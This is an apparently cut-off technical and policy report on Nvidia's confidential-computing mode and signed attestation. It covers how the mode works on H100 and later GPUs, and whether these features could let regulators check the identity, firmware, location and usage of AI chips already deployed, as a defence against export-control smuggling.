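# Confidential-computing mode on data-center GPUs and the governance of AI chips already deployed

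## What a regulator would want a deployed GPU to prove

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at once. The large GPUs that companies such as Nvidia sell to data centers train and run much of the world's AI. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have had a confidential-computing mode, which hides data and code from whoever runs the server while the GPU works on them. The mode is off by default. The chip's confidential-computing capability consists of the parts that the mode relies on, which are present even when it is off: a private key that Nvidia certifies, a startup process that records which firmware the chip has loaded, and code that signs the record.

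Nvidia built both for cloud customers who would rather not have to trust their cloud provider. Export officials and researchers who study AI treaties have since become interested in using them to check on a chip's owner on behalf of a government.

### Why governments want evidence from chips already sold

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but chips still get through. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET research center, calls the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and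 national security*).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best public estimate of the computing power smuggled to China through 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all that China had. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred from a model of undetected cases that allows for a detection rate anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The wide range is unsurprising if, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the US export agency has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale.

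Inspectors can check for chips in person, but the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, suggests the limits of doing so. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but gave no count. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia has since stopped selling to the company. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

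So a visit depends on the owner letting inspectors in and opening the server, and on the serial-number label belonging to that server. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites press reports of smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached the copies to other equipment.

Governments have another, so far mostly prospective, reason to want evidence: some AI rules depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a thousand of them running at peak would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Regulators get the training total from the developer, and *Hardware-Level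 Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had an independent technical way to check it.

Rival states would care more than a domestic regulator does about the computing that signed evidence from chips misses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the checking of large-scale computing (thousands of chips for several months) into two tasks: confirming that a party's declared uses are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. Signed evidence helps with declared uses, and with chips at known sites, whether idle or busy. It does little to find a hidden data center, since a chip that nobody connects to a network sends no signature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that, of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers could trace 15.7 million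 to an owning company, and that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

### What an update can add to finished silicon

Chipmakers could design new chips with circuits made for the purpose, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. This delay makes retrofitting appealing. Retrofitting means adding a check to chips that customers already own, through new firmware (the low-level code that starts and manages the chip), a new driver (the program through which the server operates the chip) or other software on the server.

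How long the old chips will matter is debatable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If that pace held, chips sold to date would make up about a quarter of the world's total capacity in 18 months and less than one percent by the time a slow redesign had spread, so retrofitting them would be a stopgap. But a legal threshold such as 10²⁵ operations does not rise as the world's stock of chips grows, so a few thousand H100s that can cross it this year will still be able to cross it in 2030.

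A firmware update can only use what was built into the chip. Before the H100, Nvidia's engineers tried to use new firmware to give the previous generation, Ampere, a partial form of confidential computing. The firmware could isolate a region of GPU memory and keep the data there secret, but it could not keep the code secret or stop an attacker from altering the code or data. Full protection required hardware features that the team requested late in the H100's design. Firmware can likewise change what a deployed GPU measures and when it reports, but it cannot give the chip a factory-certified key that it never had.

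The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a regulator would have to work through Nvidia to update it. The operator, meaning whoever controls the server, would then have to load the update. Baker and colleagues describe a method that doesn't rely on the chip, in which inspectors attach network taps or power sensors to existing machines. This suits old or insecure GPUs, but it requires devices that nobody has yet finished developing, as well as access to the building.

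### How a chip signs a statement about itself

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and state, which others can check without trusting the device's owner. It relies on a device key and a root of trust, both inside the GPU. The device key is a private key unique to each chip. The chip signs with this key, and Nvidia vouches for it with a certificate. The root of trust is the small part of the hardware that everyone has to trust because nothing beneath it checks it. In the H100, the root of trust starts from keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. At startup, it verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each stage then checks the next.

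Meanwhile, the GPU takes measurements. A measurement is a hash of code or settings, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of them changes. The chip stores measurements in protected slots that new data can extend but not overwrite, so firmware that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

The "verifier" in the exchange below may be a customer's program, a service that Nvidia runs, or in principle a government's server.

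1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the number into a report together with its measurements and signs the whole with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the GPU's certificate. It then follows the chain of certificates upward, each one signed by the next, until it reaches Nvidia's own root certificate. It also asks Nvidia whether the company has revoked any of them.
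4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference measurements, the values that Nvidia publishes for each release of its driver and firmware.

The operator's server carries all these messages, and the design assumes the operator may cheat. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report made when the chip was in good order. If the operator edits the report, the signature check fails. A made-up key has no certificate from Nvidia, and altered firmware gives the wrong measurements.

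A regulator would also have to trust Nvidia, which makes the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A US export agency can probably accept that, but China could hardly be expected to. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any treaty that relies on features built into chips.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can run a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer, many of which can share one physical server) inside such an area, which makes it a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's mode, designed for commercial use, connects a GPU to a confidential virtual machine so that the protection covers both processors. The customer uses attestation to check the GPU before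 sending it anything private.

In confidential cloud computing, everyone wants the attestation check to succeed, including the cloud company, which is selling the assurance. A smuggler has no such motive and can ignore the request. Attestation is therefore useful to a regulator only if someone has the authority to demand a response and failing to respond has consequences.

### Five claims a chip might support

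By itself, the exchange above shows that a particular chip, in a particular firmware state, has just responded to a challenge. Proposals for governing chips often require much more, and they tend not to distinguish between several different claims.

The simplest claim is that the chip is genuine, meaning it is the same GPU that appears in a sales record or an export license. The device key is almost enough to prove this, because only the chip that holds the key can sign a fresh random number with it, whereas anyone can copy a serial number. If Nvidia had been able to collect such signatures from every Megaspeed server that was plugged in, it would not have had to read the labels on those servers, though it would still have had to open the boxes containing the others.

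The measurements support a separate claim, that the firmware is intact. Firmware produces nearly everything else that a GPU reports, so a regulator who cannot rely on it cannot rely on the temperature reading or the operation count either. The measurements also reveal firmware that Nvidia signed but has since replaced because of a flaw. A signature check alone would accept that firmware.

To prove a chip's location, a trusted server at a known address also has to time the exchange, from sending its random number to receiving the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 150 × *t* kilometers away, so a ten-millisecond reply puts it within 1,500 kilometers. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away than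 it is, so the method can rule out locations but cannot give an address. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. CSET considers such a system, backed by physical inspections, the most robust option available, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Some supporters want to help honest owners as well as catch smugglers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China.

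Even a regulator that knew every chip's location would not know who was using it. Megaspeed's undisputed business was renting chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The chips were in Southeast Asia, where they were supposed to be, and Grunewald notes that such rentals are generally legal.

To learn what such a chip is doing, a regulator would need workload attestation, which is evidence of which software the chip ran. For example, Ansari suggests that a developer might want to demonstrate, without handing over the model, that it ran a certain safety test and got a certain result, or that it kept a prohibited dataset out of training. The GPU's startup measurements can't provide this evidence because they cover Nvidia's firmware and configuration, and the customer's program loads later. Proposals of this kind turn to trusted execution environments because the program has to be recorded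 by something the owner cannot tamper with.

A threshold like the EU's would call for the last claim, that a chip did a given amount of work, but the evidence for that claim is the weakest. GPUs count operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari classifies trustworthy on-chip metering as a research and development problem.

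Advocates of retrofitting often treat attestation as a single capability. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the Chip Security Act (a measure for checking that exported chips have not been diverted), argues that location checks would merely extend the attestation that modern GPUs already have and that Nvidia already markets for confidential computing. These GPUs do have the signing keys, but it is less clear whether an owner who has never switched on confidential-computing mode can be made to produce a signature with them, and the answer may depend on the chip's age. Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for GPU fleets (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia lists three generations that the service can monitor, but it offers attestation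 only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Anyone drafting a rule still has to settle which of the five claims need confidential-computing mode to be on, what a verifier can learn from a GPU whose owner has left the mode off, and whether a seller or a government could make owners turn it on.

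## What confidential-computing mode is and how it is switched on

Confidential-computing mode is a setting stored on the GPU's board. When it is on, the GPU starts up behind a hardware firewall, encrypts the data it exchanges with the server's processor, and works only for the confidential virtual machine the operator has assigned it to. The operator can still cut the power, but cannot read the customer's data or program, or change either without the customer noticing.

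The GPU has the security features that confidential-computing mode relies on even if its owner never turns the mode on. Since the V100, three generations before Hopper, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have checked that their startup firmware is genuine. Later chips added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Nvidia explained when it first released the mode that Hopper added the parts attestation needs, an on-chip root of trust and a startup process that measures the firmware. Each H100 also has its device key burned into fuses on the chip.

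Nvidia's status tool, nvidia-smi, reports whether a GPU is capable of confidential computing separately from whether the mode is on. In a sample printout in Nertney (2026), *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Nvidia's current instructions for administrators, one line gives the GPU's capability as "CC Capable" and another gives its state as "OFF". A server on which nobody has ever used confidential computing would therefore satisfy a contract that requires GPUs that "support" it. Nvidia's release notes of August 2025 also list the firmware needed to run the mode on the H800 and H20, the versions of Hopper that Nvidia designed for China under export limits.

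The mode isolates the customer's program by dividing the GPU's memory into a protected region, where the program runs, and an unprotected one. A firewall blocks the server's processor from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. It also blocks other GPUs from the protected region. Only the GPU's copying hardware can move data out of that region, and it encrypts the data first. Data and code stay unencrypted inside the GPU, and Nvidia considers the GPU's main memory safe from common physical attacks because it sits in the same package as the chip. The mode therefore slows a job mainly when the job moves a lot of data in and out of the GPU.

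The mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, since an attacker could use them to guess what the customer is running. A regulator who required the mode therefore could not use those counters to measure computation.

### Off, on and the states in between

Nvidia's H100 initially had three confidential-computing states: off, on and developer tools. In the off state, none of the mode's protections are active, and the GPU works with an ordinary server or virtual machine.

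When the mode is on, each confidential virtual machine on a Hopper server gets one GPU. The CPU's protections stop the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory directly, so the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU collects and decrypts it. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the link between the CPU and GPU and skip the shared area, but only with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver.

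Programmers need the performance counters to find out why their code is slow, so Nvidia added the developer-tools state, which keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers but makes the counters readable again. A GPU in this state cannot be passed off as protected, because its attestation report shows the state and Nvidia's check fails.

One GPU per virtual machine is too little for the largest models, which run across all eight GPUs of a server and move data between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. For Hopper GPUs, Nvidia addressed this with Protected PCIe, named after the standard link between a processor and its GPUs. The operator assigns all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the processor but not with each other, which Nvidia attributes to performance. Someone who tapped the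 connections between the GPUs could therefore read the data. With Protected PCIe, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

The sample printout with the state "OFF" comes from a server running in Protected PCIe, which nvidia-smi shows on a separate line as the "Multi-GPU Mode". If a rule told inspectors to look only for "CC State: ON", they would fail a server that was protecting its customer's data.

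Blackwell does not need the workaround because its GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The ordinary on state therefore extends to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, and the customer no longer has to trust the switches. Software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU arrangement in August 2025, when Nvidia's release notes still listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer who had failed to get it working later confirmed that it ran with the 590 series of the driver. By April 2026, Nertney's guide listed it as supported on the B200. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds Rubin to the platforms that support the mode.

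| State | Generation | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | All | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| On, one GPU | Hopper, Blackwell | Encrypted | None |
| Developer tools | Hopper, Blackwell | Encrypted, with counters readable | As in the on state |
| Protected PCIe | Hopper, eight-GPU servers | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| On, up to eight GPUs | Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted |

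### The default, and an apparent exception

The mode is off until somebody turns it on. Nvidia's introduction to the mode calls the off state "standard" H100 operation. Nertney's 2026 guide, also from Nvidia, gives the commands that turn off both the mode and Protected PCIe under the heading of returning GPUs to normal operation. Both descriptions imply that chips leave the factory with the mode off.

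One Nvidia page seems to contradict this. Many data centers package each program with everything it needs in a container, and use software called Kubernetes to spread the containers over a cluster of servers. Nvidia offers an add-on, the GPU Operator, that manages the GPUs in such a cluster. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, the add-on has a component that manages the mode, and its cluster-wide setting defaults to "on".

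That default is the value the management software applies when an administrator has not chosen one. To apply it, the software has to change the stored setting on each GPU and reset the GPU. The page documents Nvidia's confidential-containers design, which Nvidia's *Release Notes* describe as meant for organizations in regulated industries that don't trust the infrastructure they run on. Anyone following the page has already decided to use the mode and bought servers that support it. The page does not describe the state of a GPU as it leaves the factory, or of one that an operator manages in some other way.

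Even within such a cluster, the administrator can label a single server "off", which overrides the cluster-wide value. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* rules out turning the mode on for only some of a server's GPUs in this design. The setting is still a modest precedent, because Nvidia already ships software that turns the mode on unless an administrator decides otherwise, though only for customers who sought it out.

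### What a server needs first

The GPU cannot provide the mode's protection alone. The customer's program starts on the server's main processor, where the operator could read it if that processor had no trusted execution environment. Nvidia therefore requires an AMD processor with SEV-SNP or an Intel processor with TDX, the companies' technologies for running confidential virtual machines. Nertney's 2026 guide lists three AMD generations (Milan, Genoa and Turin) and two from Intel (Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids). An H100 in a server with an older processor has the full capability, but its owner has no supported way to use the mode.

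Even with a suitable processor, the administrator has to switch on its protections in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. On AMD machines, the settings to enable include SEV-SNP and its coverage of memory. On Intel machines, they are memory encryption, TDX and the TDX module loader. The menus vary by manufacturer.

The server's operating system, called the host, must also be able to start confidential virtual machines. For the first general release, *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) required administrators to build a special version of the Linux kernel and apply two Nvidia patches. The 2026 guide instead starts from standard releases of Ubuntu Linux. Administrators also have to keep Nvidia's driver off the host, because the whole GPU is assigned to the virtual machine and the driver must run there. According to Nvidia's operations guide of late 2025, the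 virtual machine cannot use the GPU if the host's driver takes control of it.

Lastly, the GPU's firmware has to be recent enough. The 2023 guide told administrators whose H100s had firmware older than version 96.00.5E to contact Nvidia for upgrade instructions. By August 2025 the minimum for the H100 and H200 had risen to 96.00.D9, which Nvidia distributes to server owners as part of its Hopper firmware release 1.8.0. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier on machines that use these features. An H100 sold in 2023 may therefore need a firmware update before its owner could comply with a requirement to use the mode, even if the rest of the server is ready.

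### The command and the reset

Once the server is ready, an administrator with full privileges on the host can turn on the mode with one command. The command runs an Nvidia script that writes the new setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, where it survives restarts and power cuts. The GPU adopts the setting at its next reset, which clears the GPU's memory, so any running job is lost.

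The command can also come from outside the operating system. Data-center servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets technicians restart or repair the server remotely. Nvidia provides commands for changing the mode through this controller, so an operator could in principle switch a whole fleet without logging in to any server's operating system. The operator would still have to stop all work on each GPU first.

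Secure Boot, a common protection that lets a server load only signed system software, prevents the host from changing the GPU's mode. To get around this, according to Nertney's 2026 guide, an administrator must disable Secure Boot or run the commands from inside a virtual machine.

### From reset to a running program

After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the chip's contents and sets up the firewall before opening the link to the rest of the server. The chip measures its firmware during startup. The operator then starts a confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached, and the customer loads Nvidia's driver inside it.

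The driver and the GPU next have to agree on encryption keys over a connection that the operator can watch. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a device and setting up a secure channel to it. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same number, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot work it out. They then use this number to derive the keys that protect their traffic.

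Nvidia has published little about what happens on the GPU's side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver and intercepting its exchanges with an H100. They found that when the mode is on, the driver sets up the SPDM session before the GPU's main management firmware launches. They also concluded that SEC2, a small processor on the GPU, produces the attestation report and is the only processor that can reach the device key. Speakers at a 2023 conference had said a different processor handled attestation, while Nvidia's patents described SEC2 as doing it. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not affect security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. Unlike the device key, the session keys last only as long as the session.

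The customer can now ask for the attestation report. The GPU can store up to 64 measurements. Measuring every register and all of memory would be impractical, so Nvidia measures selected settings that matter most for security and show that the GPU has finished configuring itself for the mode. The verifier compares the results with two sets of reference measurements, one for the GPU's startup firmware and one for the driver, because Nvidia releases the firmware and driver on separate schedules.

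Whoever writes the attestation policy decides what counts as a pass. The 2023 guide lists 28 checks, including whether the certificate chain is valid, whether the random number matches and whether the measurements agree with Nvidia's. But the sample program in the same guide approves any machine where the software finds an Nvidia GPU and obtains a report from it. A contract or regulation that required only "attested" GPUs could be met with the sample policy.

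The GPU runs none of the customer's programs until a marker called the ready state is set. A successful attestation sets it automatically if the customer runs the check with administrator privileges. The customer can also set it by hand with a single command, without passing attestation, so a third party cannot take the ready state as proof that a check took place. According to Nertney, the marker is meant to prevent accidental use of a GPU before anyone has confirmed that it is sound.

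*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's own guides, which are the better authority on the order of events, put the key exchange before attestation and use the ready state to hold back work. Kubernetes has a separate label, confusingly also called a ready state, that becomes "true" as soon as the manager has turned the mode on, whether or not anyone has attested the GPU.

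### One H100, from delivery to a passed attestation

Nertney's 2023 guide, revised in early 2024, describes this path on an AMD server. Its sample printouts come from more than one machine, so the version numbers below do not all match, but an owner of a new H100 would have followed the same sequence at the time.

1. The administrator enables SEV-SNP in the BIOS, installs the patched Linux kernel and restarts the server. The kernel's log confirms that it has found the processor's protections.
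2. The administrator runs Nvidia's script to query the GPU. It prints "CC mode is off", the state in which the chip arrived.
3. The administrator runs the script again to set the mode to on and reset the GPU.
4. The administrator tells the host to reserve the H100 for virtual machines, which has to be done again each time the host restarts, and starts a confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached.
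5. Inside the virtual machine, the customer checks the log for signs that memory encryption is active, then installs Nvidia's driver (version 550.54.15 in the guide). The driver opens the SPDM session by itself. The customer also sets the driver to stay loaded, because unloading it would destroy the session keys, and the GPU would need another reset before it could agree on new ones.
6. The customer runs nvidia-smi, which prints "CC status: ON". The GPU still accepts no work.
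7. The customer runs Nvidia's verification program. It finds one GPU, with driver 535.86.05 and firmware 96.00.5e.00.01, and validates the chip's certificates and asks Nvidia whether any have been revoked. It then confirms that the report contains the random number it generated and that the signature is good.
8. The program obtains Nvidia's reference measurements for that driver and that firmware, checks Nvidia's signatures on them, and compares them with the report. They match, and it prints "GPU Attested Successfully".
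9. The ready state is set, and the customer's programs can run.

Most of the work comes before the third step and involves the GPU very little. An operator who already runs confidential virtual machines could turn on the mode in minutes, but one with unsuitable processors would have to replace servers.

By itself, the passed check is also evidence only for the customer, because the program ran inside the customer's virtual machine and displayed its result there. To convince someone elsewhere, the customer would have to forward the signed report or use a remote verifier such as the one Nvidia hosts. The remote party would also want evidence from the main processor, since a sound GPU is of little use if the operator can read the customer's virtual machine. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks an Nvidia GPU and the confidential virtual machine together.

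### Who can turn it off, and who would notice

Whoever controls the host can turn the mode off with the same script that turned it on, but customers who rent a virtual machine generally cannot. In Moon (2025), *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, a Microsoft Azure customer describes running the script inside a rented machine to turn the mode off, and getting the error "Operation not permitted". A Microsoft moderator replied that only the host could change the setting and suggested renting a different type of machine, with the same GPU but the mode off. Customers on such a cloud choose the mode by choosing a product, and the cloud company decides how many of each to offer.

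An operator cannot turn the mode off while a customer is using the GPU without the customer noticing. The change takes effect only with a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the session keys, stopping the customer's job. If the operator then offered the same GPU with the mode off, the customer's software would find no protected session, and a careful customer would take their business elsewhere.

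A regulator with no virtual machine on the server would not notice a change of mode, because the change sends no message to Nvidia or anyone else. The output of nvidia-smi and the labels Kubernetes attaches to a server are unsigned, so an operator could alter or invent them. Only a fresh signed report is evidence if the operator is uncooperative, and it describes the GPU only at the moment of the challenge. An operator could turn the mode on to pass an inspection and turn it off again that afternoon.

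Nvidia recommends regular attestation even to customers who want the protection for themselves. A regulator who needed to know that a GPU had kept the mode on for a year would have to request attestation from it at times the operator could not predict. In Nvidia's published procedure, the request reaches the GPU through the driver inside a confidential virtual machine, so the operator would have to keep such a virtual machine running or let a customer's respond on the operator's behalf.

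## Which governance checks need the mode

Nvidia's published procedure for attesting a GPU assumes that the owner has already turned on confidential-computing mode. If that were the only way to get a signed statement out of a chip, a government hoping to check chips remotely would face a discouraging argument:

1. The checks need statements that the chip has signed.
2. Deployed chips sign such statements only in confidential-computing mode.
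3. Operators leave the mode off.
4. So the checks fail on most deployed chips.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether a GPU signs with the mode off depends on its generation and firmware, and whether operators leave the mode off depends largely on how much of a burden turning it on would be. We can examine what the checks need without settling either question.

Some checks need only the GPU's signature. They require the mode only if the GPU will not sign without it, and new firmware or a newer chip might remove that restriction. Other checks need the mode's isolation, because they concern something the operator could otherwise tamper with. For these, a signature from a GPU with the mode off would prove little.

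For each of the five claims, the table shows whether a check requires the device key, a fresh signature made with that key, a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor (CPU), or the mode. The last column lists alternatives to the chip's signature.

| Claim | Device key | Fresh signature | Protected CPU environment | The mode | Alternative to the chip's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
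| Identity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Inspection, return of the chip, hardware fingerprint |
| Intact firmware | Yes | Yes, over the measurements | No | No | None in the proposals below |
| Location | Yes | Yes, and quickly | No | No | Inspection, return of the chip |
| Workload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless inspectors can replay the work | Network taps |
| Amount of computation | Yes | Yes, over a counter the owner cannot change | Only if the CPU does the counting | Does not help, because it turns the counters off | Power sensors, billing records |

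If GPUs will sign with the mode off, the argument that governance checks need the mode fails for identity, firmware and location, but it still holds for most forms of workload attestation.

### Identity and firmware

A signature made with the device key proves which chip is responding, even if the operator controls the rest of the server. The mode's firewall and encryption do not strengthen this proof.

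The usual alternative to a signature is a label, which is easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. A replica with no working GPU cannot produce a signature, and the paper suggests using serial numbers for a first screening and attestation by a powered-on chip for confirmation.

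Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs no remote signature. The US export agency would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centers already swap out failed GPUs, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that the returns would add little to this work. They cite a supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 GPUs a year. The added work would be small only if the agency asked for very few chips, since recalling one in a hundred each year would more than triple the number of swaps. Once officials have a chip, they can put it in a suitable server and turn on the mode themselves, so the owner's settings no longer matter.

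Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, avoid using the device key because they worry that an adversary with the right laboratory tools could extract it. Their program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to increment a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the processors reach the counter, and this order is the chip's fingerprint. The verifier sends a new seed each time, which changes the race so that the owner can't replay an old result. On 24 rented H200s, the program matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the right GPU, and 100 percent when it could use the better of two runs.

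Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same through shipping, restarts and temperature changes, or that the method can tell thousands of chips apart. The verifier also has to record each chip's fingerprints before it is sold. For H100s already deployed, someone would have to record them now and be sure which chip each set came from.

The GPU signs the measurements it took at startup to show that its firmware is intact. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting such measurements in a trusted execution environment as the ideal, because then only the device can see them or pass them on. Firmware measurements don't seem to need this. They are hardly secret, since Nvidia publishes the values they should match, and the signature already protects them from alteration.

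A bigger worry is that an owner might reinstall old firmware with a known flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concerns treaties between states, rates the H100's protection against this as probably not secure enough and says new chips may be necessary. Signed measurements would reveal the rollback only if the owner had to keep supplying them.

### Location

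Ping-based location verification needs the same signature, but the verifier also times how long it takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan with no named author, describes the steps. The chip's owner first opens the data center's firewall to a set of landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known addresses. The CPU in the GPU's server connects to one landmark on the GPU's behalf, and that landmark passes the chip's address to others near the chip's claimed location. Each landmark typically times 20 round trips and keeps the shortest, the one least affected by network congestion. It converts this time into a distance, and the landmarks combine their distances to find the region where the chip is likely to be.

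The GPU must sign the messages, and the CPU must do no more than relay them. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the landmark checks the signature on the same reply that it times. If the GPU signed only at the start of the session and ordinary pings followed, a smuggler could leave a server in Malaysia to answer the pings while the GPU worked in Shenzhen.

The chip therefore needs a key that its owner cannot read, and it must sign quickly on demand. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the chip's apparent distance. A verifier can subtract the usual signing time, but only if that time is steady. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and report that each run of their fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds. A one percent variation in that time could hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometers, so for now the program is much better suited to identifying chips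 than to locating them.

None of these steps uses the mode's encryption or firewall, though proposals tend to describe the check as part of confidential computing. Ansari, for instance, notes that the H100 contains a trusted execution environment that could host location attestation. The check would use only that environment's protected key and its ability to sign.

The precision of a location estimate depends on the landmarks. The unsigned plan cites research that located machines to within 100 kilometers in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The method measures normal delays between known places instead of assuming that signals travel at the speed of light. However, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, an adversary with unused private fiber can reply faster than normal and make a chip appear closer than it is. The speed-of-light limit still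 holds against such an adversary, but it rules out much less territory.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Estimates of how long the work would take vary more. Transformer cites an estimate of as little as six months from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years.

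Some of the work may depend on the chip. Avellar and Grunewald's plan includes giving each chip a unique secret key and storing it securely. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is already on the chip, so a firmware update would be enough. He seems to be right about the H100, but a verifier would have less reason to trust an older GPU that left the factory without such a key.

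### What the H100 demonstration established

Supporters of location checks often cite a demonstration that worked on H100s. Transformer reports that it used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that governments would not have to build their own. Avellar and Grunewald call it a "rudimentary version" of the method. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* refers to "working prototypes" in reply to trade associations that call the technology untested.

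None of these accounts specifies whether the H100s were in confidential-computing mode. If the developers used Nvidia's published attestation procedure, the mode was presumably on, and the demonstration would show that an owner willing to run a confidential virtual machine can prove roughly where a chip is. If they obtained signatures with the mode off, they would have disproved the claim that deployed chips sign only in the mode, at least for the H100. Unless the test configuration is known, the demonstration is good evidence for the timing method but not evidence for or against the claim that signing depends on the mode.

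Reports about Nvidia's own location software are similarly ambiguous. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites unnamed sources who described an optional update that would use the GPUs' "confidential computing capabilities", which could mean either the keys and signing firmware or the mode. Avellar and Grunewald add that the feature was due first on Blackwell, which fits with Fleet Intelligence offering attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper.

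Even if a GPU could sign only in the mode, a location check would need the mode only briefly. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the export agency asks exporters or owners to start the pings. An owner with a suitable server could turn on the mode, answer the landmarks and turn the mode off, which would take two resets. Owners might tolerate that once a quarter, but resetting for every check would rule out the near-real-time monitoring that Avellar and Grunewald list as an advantage of the method.

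### Workloads

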